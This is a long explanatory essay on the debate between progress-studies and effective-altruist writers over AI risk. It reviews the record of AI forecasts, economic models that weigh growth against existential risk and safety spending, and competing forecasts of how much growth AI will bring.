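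Collier responded to the question of whether progress is unstoppable or fragile by suggesting that people can also choose which technologies to speed up. Crawford agreed that this was possible, but he heard far more people praising the idea than working out what to do in particular fields. Without that work, he said, the idea "slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress". Some effective altruists no longer think technology is unstoppable. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger visible.

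Collier also questioned the movement's nostalgia. Its members often admire the confident 1950s, but she pointed out that electrification, cars, radio and plastics mostly date from the 1880s to the 1930s, when fear about what technology was doing to society was widespread. She thinks the later confidence came from stability rather than rapid change.

### The record of AI forecasts

Some of the dispute about P(doom) concerns what the number means. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post by someone who generally favours putting numbers on uncertainty, argues that a P(doom) of 15% differs in kind from the probability that a bridge will collapse. Engineers can compare a bridge with many others, but there are no earlier AI transitions to use for comparison.

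A brief from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses a die to illustrate the problem. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. You know nothing about the other three, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Giving that range is more honest than giving a single estimate such as one in three, and more useful than refusing to answer. Someone whose range for AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 30% can ask which precautions would be worthwhile even at 1%.

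Nobody can check a P(doom) directly, but many forecasts about how fast AI would improve have now come due. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three standard tests, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, many of them about other subjects.

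Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had asked Crawford the question that led to the 2021 post. In October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts over the previous eighteen months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off and that AI experts had also underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

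| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
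| When AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Forecasters did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of computer use and programming, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

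This record supports Collier's view that AI progress is not completely unpredictable. Some forecasts a year ahead were nearly exact, and giving numbers let people find their mistakes. Todd, unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, had often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

It also supports Crawford's distrust of confident numbers. In the survey, more than a thousand specialists gave a median estimate of about 2054 for the kind of result that OpenAI announced less than two years later. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. If experts can be so wrong about mathematics, where success is easy to define, their figures for a catastrophe that has never happened deserve little trust.

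But most of the large errors were in the same direction, which doesn't support Crawford's position. If progress is faster than people expect, they have less time to build defences and learn from small failures. The forecasts are much less informative about whether capable AI will be dangerous. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought far too aggressive. AI wipes out humanity in one of its two endings, but the scenario's good record on speed is only weak evidence for that ending.

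### Relations in 2026

The two movements still share institutions. The progress movement's online forum runs on software from LessWrong, and Asterisk publishes writers from both sides. Open Philanthropy was already funding innovation policy and metascience at the time of Collier and Crawford's exchange, and it has since added an Abundance and Growth Fund. On the progress movement's forum, Causey asked Crawford whether the two movements had become too closely associated (*All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*). Crawford replied that the progress community had its own identity, and that he had known nothing about effective altruism when he first became interested in progress.

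Some effective altruists think Crawford treats them unfairly. A critic in the EA Forum discussion *Progress Studies Vs EA* complained that he offers little evidence for his generalisations and presents effective altruism as a poor alternative so that he can dismiss it. The critic's example was a thread in which Crawford cited Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as evidence that effective altruist ideas lead to terrible decisions.

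People also cross between the camps. Michael Nielsen, who wrote the 2018 essay on declining scientific productivity with Patrick Collison, gave a talk in January 2026 on the risks of superintelligence. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

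Bostrom's 2026 paper upset people who had long admired him. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked it together with a paper by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He says both papers argue for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. A critic there expected people to ignore such qualifications and quote the surgery comparison as vague support for going faster. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reposted the abstract, including the surgery comparison, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract does state that the analysis takes the standpoint of existing people, and it recommends a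 brief pause before full deployment.

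## Does faster growth raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" assumes that a delay can reduce risk, and compares that reduction with the losses the delay causes. A few economists have studied how growth itself affects the risk. One of their models has become the progress movement's main formal argument that faster growth is safer.

The model began in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), a draft Aschenbrenner wrote at Columbia University. A year later he retold it in an essay for the second issue of Works in Progress, which Cowen called "very useful" in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) on Marginal Revolution. Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, then an economist at Oxford. Their paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), gives the fullest account of it. Open Philanthropy and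 the Centre for Effective Altruism helped pay for the work.

### Why standing still may not be safe

The models use a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, and

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Economists often use a hazard of 0.1% a year, taken from Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. As with Taleb's repeated gambles, any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe, so a civilisation has a chance of a very long future only if its hazard falls towards zero fast enough for the sum of its yearly hazards to stay finite.

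Trammell and Aschenbrenner start by assuming that the hazard of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops at today's level keeps today's hazard forever. Going backwards wouldn't help either. If a shock returned the world to 1924, the hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If technology keeps advancing, humanity passes through each level once, and

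cumulative risk = sum over all levels of (hazard at that level × years spent there)

Suppose a dangerous period of technological development carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 100 years at today's pace. The chance of surviving it is 82%. If development is twice as fast and the annual risk stays the same, the period lasts 50 years and the chance of survival rises to 90%. Faster growth looks reckless to people living at the time because it brings the danger sooner, but it also exposes them to that danger for fewer years. If no safer period follows, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace.

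People who care mostly about the next few decades may therefore have a reason to slow technology down, while people who care about the distant future do not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention this odd consequence in their slides for a January 2025 conference.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect that safer stretch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by letting society give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

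δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The hazard rate |
| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall level of danger |
| A | The level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume |
| x | The share of that maximum that society does consume, between 0 and 1; it gives up the rest for safety |
| α | How strongly better technology raises the hazard |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers it |

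They assume that β is larger than α, and their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With those values, if technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps consuming what it did before and puts the whole gain into safety, x halves and the hazard also halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. So a growing society can always become safer without consuming less.

Whether a society wants to give up consumption for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Poor people need the extra consumption and will accept a lot of danger to get it. Rich people gain little from consuming more and would lose a very pleasant life if they died, so they give up more and more for safety. As a result, the hazard first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern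 economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of long-term survival only if γ is above 1. Impatient people behave this way too, so the argument doesn't need Cowen's zero discount rate.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, growth is 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology instantly jumps ahead ten years, humanity avoids ten years of hazard, a cumulative risk of about 0.011, and its chance of survival rises to about 65.7%.

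That gain is small for an argument people rely on so heavily. If whatever advanced humanity by ten years also brought a one-off extinction risk above 1.1%, the risk would outweigh the benefit.

### Where the result fails

The model assumes that governments tighten safety as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen if they don't. In their simple case, the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x shrinks on a fixed timetable, as 1/(1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Some real safety measures, such as installing germicidal lamps, follow a timetable that faster AI would not shorten much.

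The result also applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, not when AI speeds up while medicine, law and computer security advance at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce the risk more than changing the speed of research in general, which is the argument for differential technology development.

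Aschenbrenner's original version of the model allowed for a worse possibility. It sets the hazard at δ̄ × C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. If ε is far enough above β, catastrophe eventually comes whatever society does, because a growing population adds to the danger faster than safety research can reduce it. He found this case "surprisingly possible", partly because Bloom and colleagues found that research yields less and less. The movement cites the same finding to show that the world needs more researchers, but it also makes the bleakest version of the movement's favourite model more likely. Aschenbrenner set the case aside because no policy could help if it were true.

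The philosopher David Thorstad objected that this version ties risk to consumption, even though technology seems to drive the worst risks, as Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making the hazard depend on technology.

For AI, the biggest difficulty is "transition risk", which comes from developing or introducing a new technology, such as switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. The dangers discussed so far are "state risks", which last as long as a technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level. If ζ is 1, it also doubles the hazard, so the total risk stays the same, as in Russian roulette with a fixed number of turns. If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. Hurrying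 still helps by itself only if ζ is below 1. If all the risk is transition risk, stopping altogether is the safest choice.

A good enough government could change this, because faster progress would prompt it to take stricter precautions. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the effect, because it treats every precaution as protecting against all the experiments under way. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses does work like that, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

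In the newest version of their paper, dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reposted the abstract with the comment "Self-recommending". According to a more guarded passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast as well as too slow if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, used the paper to present faster AI as "the solution to AI risk". This greatly overstates the paper's conclusion, because a safest growth rate above zero could still be slower than the present one, and the paper does not estimate how dangerous AI is.

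Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against using their result to oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes society safer largely by leading it to adopt strict regulation sooner. They cite Andreessen's manifesto as an example of the opposite view and say that their paper does not support it. The post *safe stasis fallacy*, published on the movement's own forum, accepts that standing still is dangerous but leaves open whether to accelerate, build defences first or shut AI down.

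### Jones's gamble

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treats AI as a gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

In his simpler model, society can run the AI for as many years as it likes, with a probability δ of extinction each year. It should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

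where g is the growth rate with AI and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should run the AI until people are so rich that v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
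|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the limit for v is 5, which Americans have already passed, so society should switch the AI off at once in all three cases. Jones says that his two values for δ are "completely made up". He learned that the answer changes sharply when the inputs change.

His richer model puts all the danger at the start. Society adopts AI, everyone dies with some probability, and the survivors enjoy faster growth. He calculated the largest risk worth taking in several cases, including a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite straight away:

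| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows where the figures of 35% and 4.9% come from. It assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, with a one-off probability p of extinction. It also assumes that people discount the future at 2% a year, consumption c starts at 1, and death counts as zero.

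Suppose first that a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which corresponds to γ = 1. With growth at rate g, ln c equals gt after t years. Adding up all future years with the discount gives

value = 6/0.02 + g/0.02² = 300 + 2,500g

This comes to 350 at 2% growth and 550 at 10%. The gamble is worth (1 − p) × 550, so it breaks even with 2% growth when p is about 36%.

Now suppose that a year of life is worth 6 + (1 − 1/c), which corresponds to γ = 2. The same sum gives

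value = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This is 325 at 2% growth and about 341.7 at 10%. Break-even now requires (1 − p) × 341.7 = 325, so p is about 5%.

Both formulas start at 6 and put the same value on the first extra dollar, but they diverge at high levels of consumption. After fifty years of 10% growth, people consume 148 times their starting amount. The logarithm then raises the value of a year from 6 to 11, while the other formula raises it to 6.99 and can never exceed 7. Someone whose life is worth 6 has little reason to accept much risk of losing it for a gain of at most 1, and even infinite consumption raises the break-even risk only to about 7%. With γ at 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the same calculation gives about 10%.

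Most estimates put γ above 1. But economists infer them from evidence such as asset prices and decisions about how much to work, and nobody has observed how people value a 148-fold rise in income.

The two models are also hard to combine into an argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires γ above 1, because otherwise rich societies don't buy enough safety to survive. In Jones's model, the same assumption means that extra wealth justifies very little risk. Someone who believes growth will make humanity safer should therefore be reluctant to accept existential risk for the sake of growth.

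Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't diminish in value the way extra dollars do. In the example, half of the 2% discount rate can represent a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. If AI halves that chance, the discount rate for the future with AI falls to 1.5%, and the break-even risk for γ = 2 rises from 5% to 29%. Medical gains therefore do much more than income gains to justify taking a large risk.

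When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk of extinction falls if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also lengthens lives. He explains this surprising second result by imagining a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction in return. That reasoning counts a larger population as a benefit in itself.

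### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build AI and asks what reducing the danger is worth to them. He starts from Covid, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. They gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

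Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, or roughly $7,000 per American per year. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures don't count future generations, and giving some weight to a future population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4%.

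The calculation makes the dispute over longtermism somewhat less important, since selfish people who expect to live another forty years would also want a large safety budget. Its main weakness is that Jones assumes how effective the spending would be. No one knows whether AI safety research could use 8% of GDP, or even a tenth of that, without wasting most of it. On the other hand, the 1% risk he uses is lower than the median answers of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers he cites.

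In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach similar conclusions using a model in which the hazard rises as AI makes the economy grow. When γ is above 1, they find that very little extinction risk is tolerable, however much AI speeds up growth. They also conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify far more safety research than the world now does.

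### Who decides, and against which rivals

In all these models, a single planner or one typical person weighs the risk for everybody. In reality, a few companies and governments make the decisions and collect much of the profit, while the whole world shares the risk. Jones thinks the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research but does not develop it.

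Modeling society as a single planner also leaves out disagreement between people. By Jones's reasoning, someone in a very poor country has more to gain from growth than a comfortable American, and so should accept a larger gamble. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than he does.

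Governments also don't behave like the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even by the ordinary cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety. If so, wealth has not yet produced the safety that the model predicts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this argument and reply that slowing growth reduces the total risk only if governments' underspending is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

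Rivalry could cause such a failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that getting richer doesn't remove that fear. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer while building up their nuclear arsenals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build human-level AI and choose between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it makes a disaster more likely on one side of a threshold and less likely on the other. In some circumstances, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor would help. So the same growth in computing power could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending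 on how many firms are racing and what rules bind them.

### The option to wait

Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but acknowledges that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be better. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post explaining and extending Jones's paper for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause results. The corrected version shows that some pause is best in cases the original had missed.

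In the worked example, a pause may need to lower the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Suppose adopting AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction, and society could wait a year, growing at 2%, before adopting it. With γ = 2, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. With γ = 1, or with γ = 2 if AI would also halve the death rate, waiting has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points. If AI would also have eliminated the whole of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% annual risk from other dangers, the required reduction rises by roughly another 0.1 points.

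In the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a critic suggested that the argument for speed fails if the peak of the risk curve is high enough, as it might be with AI. A society that has to pass through the peak still does better to do so quickly, so a high peak alone doesn't refute the model. But it makes lowering the peak beforehand more valuable.

Several papers from late 2026 study this question over months instead of centuries. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. In the paper's worked example, humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during those months.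 The average hazard is about 900 times the 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so on its own it raises the total risk. A pause stops the steps, but the existing models remain dangerous. Slowing down or pausing can reduce the risk only if researchers use the time to make later models safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same 75%, assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If nothing went wrong during that year, the risk would fall from 75% to about 39%.

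Gan looks for a plan that would keep the monthly risk under a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. In his plan, a lab first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

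Gan disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about what makes society safer. In their main model, society becomes safer by getting richer, so waiting only prolongs the danger. In Gan's model, researchers can learn to make AI safer while its capabilities stand still, so waiting can be the safest choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that whether waiting is safer depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, and that people's preferences can't settle the question. Gan notes that nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

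## How much growth will AI bring?

Whether it makes sense to delay AI depends on what people give up by waiting. Suppose AI raises growth in income per person from 2% a year to 2.5%. A year's delay then leaves people about 0.5% poorer at every later date than they would have been. If AI raises growth to 20%, the same delay leaves them 15% poorer for as long as the boom lasts.

But an AI that could produce 20% growth would do most of the work that people do now, including research, and it is the kind of system that people who fear extinction have in mind. Someone who expects AI to add only half a percentage point of growth has much less reason to hurry its development.

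### The case for explosive growth

In June 2023 Asterisk published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI and later a founder of Mechanize. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Ten years at 20% would produce roughly as much growth as 90 years at 2%. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

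Besiroglu's argument starts from the economist Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. An economy with twice as many workers and machines could run two copies of everything and produce twice as much. But the extra people would also have new ideas, which everybody could use, so output would more than double.

For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Besiroglu thinks this loop made growth accelerate over thousands of years, then stalled in the twentieth century because human populations can grow by only a few percent a year. Companies can build computers to run AI workers much faster than parents can raise children, so AI would restart the loop.

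Machines that can do every task also remove labour as a limit on production. In the simplest model of such an economy,

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose machines do all the work, people invest 20% of output, each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows only 3% a year. If new ideas make the machines four times as productive, growth rises to 27%. So full automation isn't enough by itself to cause explosive growth, which comes from machines that keep improving because other machines do the research.

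Many economists have built models with this result. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists several, including work by Besiroglu and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who wrote the model of growth and existential risk. As precedents, Besiroglu also cites the faster growth that followed the invention of farming and later the Industrial Revolution, and the several East Asian economies that have grown by more than 10% a year. Clancy replied that the East Asian economies were catching up with richer ones, and that none of these accelerations came from a sudden supply of extra intelligence.

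### The case for modest gains

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, as Charles Jones notes in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). An office computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

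The economist Eli Dourado gives a smaller example, quoted in *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. As a teenager with a dial-up modem, he decided that online video would never work. It did work, but he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

Cowen, a sceptic on this question, offered a first guess in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half of a percentage point a year to American growth. After fifty years, an extra half point a year would make income per person about $275,000 instead of $215,000.

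By mid-2026 he was using the top of that range. In Sana's podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he says that at least 40% of the American economy, and perhaps half, is "awfully sluggish". He means government, nonprofits, much of higher education and the worst parts of health care. New organisations may need a generation to displace the old ones. Cowen (2025) also argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that unproductive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy. If AI makes software nearly free, people will spend a larger part of their income on hospitals and schools.

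Cowen bases his estimate of half a percentage point on the years from 1995 to 1998, when better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about that much. He agrees that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but thinks the limit is how fast people adopt it. The precedent is a reason to believe half a point is possible, but it is weak evidence that AI can't add more, because it can't show how much a better technology would add with the same people adopting it.

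Clancy argues that there will be "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and nobody can learn how a drug affects people over five years in less than five years. Some jobs leave no data for an AI to learn from. Doctors, plumbers and builders need licences or permits. People go to concerts even when they own recordings. Some work adds nothing overall, as when rival advertisers use better AI against each other. He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks all of them together probably would.

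Weak demand could also limit growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing very quickly, but argue that double-digit growth needs several other things to happen at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must be able to afford what machines produce and keep spending heavily on it, and firms must expect enough sales to invest. AI must also speed up research without causing cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5% growth a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, which would make people about twice as rich by 2041.

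### The assumption that divides Clancy and Besiroglu

Imagine a drug company with a quarter of its staff on each of four tasks: choosing diseases to target, designing molecules, planning production and running trials. AI learns to do everything except the trials, instantly and for nothing. If the displaced staff leave, the company produces no more drugs than before, because the trials need as much work as ever. If they all retrain to run trials, it can produce four times as many. However clever the AI becomes, the company can't do better than that until someone automates the trials:

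largest possible gain = 1 ÷ share of the work that still needs people

Clancy used a similar example, in which half the tasks are automated and speed doubles. This ceiling limits the total gain, but annual growth also depends on how long the economy takes to reach it. A fourfold gain over seventy years is growth of 2% a year, while the same gain over ten years is about 15% a year.

Clancy thinks the twentieth century was like the seventy-year version. In his illustration, machines take over 1% of tasks each year and the freed workers move to the tasks that remain. Inventing also becomes 1% harder each year, so the extra workers only keep progress steady. Besiroglu replied that even if a quarter of all tasks stayed beyond AI's abilities, AI might raise output tenfold or a hundredfold, because large amounts of cheap digital labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. Growth would stay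 slow only if automation took about a century.

By the end, Besiroglu and Clancy agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up or become complete. They disagree about whether AI will take over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Besiroglu expects it to, because a general AI could learn many tasks at once, and investors can buy more computing power whenever they want more automation. The remaining human work would also become expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to automate it. Clancy answers that rising wages have given companies that reason for a century, yet growth did not accelerate.

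The drug trials show why this is hard to settle. Besiroglu proposes running many trials in parallel, designing them better and using AI predictions to skip some. Clancy rightly calls these hopes speculative, but it is also speculative to assume that none of them will work.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. They use a number, σ, for how easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, an economy needs every task in fixed proportions. At one or above, no task is essential. If AI did work worth a share s of GDP in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

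(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At their preferred value of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. This estimate leaves out the displaced workers, who could do other jobs and raise output further.

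In their full model, automation speeds up research. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. So Clancy and Besiroglu could both accept this model without changing their forecasts.

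AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward. AI has to automate nearly everything before growth takes off, whereas someone could do enormous harm by using it to break one link, such as the financial system. If that is right, Cowen's growth forecast implies that delaying AI would sacrifice less growth, but not that AI is safer. That is awkward for his view that America should press ahead.

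His partial answer is that GDP badly measures the gains he expects. He thinks that over about forty years AI will help cure "basically" everything that kills people. A cure for pancreatic cancer would have no earlier price, so statisticians couldn't easily turn its value into a growth rate. On his view, the main harm from delaying AI would be lost lives rather than lost income.

### What the figures for 2026 show

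The forecasts are far enough apart that data should eventually rule some of them out:

| Source | Yearly growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | about 2.5% | for decades |
| Jones and Tonetti, with automation as in the past | 2.5% | by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5%, as a baseline | next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, with automation as in computing | nearly 10% | by 2040 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 10–15% | if AI develops as he expects |
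| Besiroglu | 20% or more, with 65% probability | once AI can do most human tasks |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more, as a possibility | the decade after his 2024 essay |

Axios reported in November 2026 that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. This is weak evidence for Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, which begins with growth of 4.2%. Growth in the second quarter was 1.5%, according to Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), a Chinese commentary, so the two quarters averaged about 2.9%. Jones and Tonetti's figure is also for income per person, which grows more slowly than the whole economy when the population is rising.

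Part of the third-quarter growth came from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports an estimate that AI will account for more than half of net American investment by 2028. Spending on that scale can raise growth for several years whether Cowen or Besiroglu is right.

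Output per hour is a better test, because it should rise if AI lets people do more in the same time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find, in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth has causes that mostly predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

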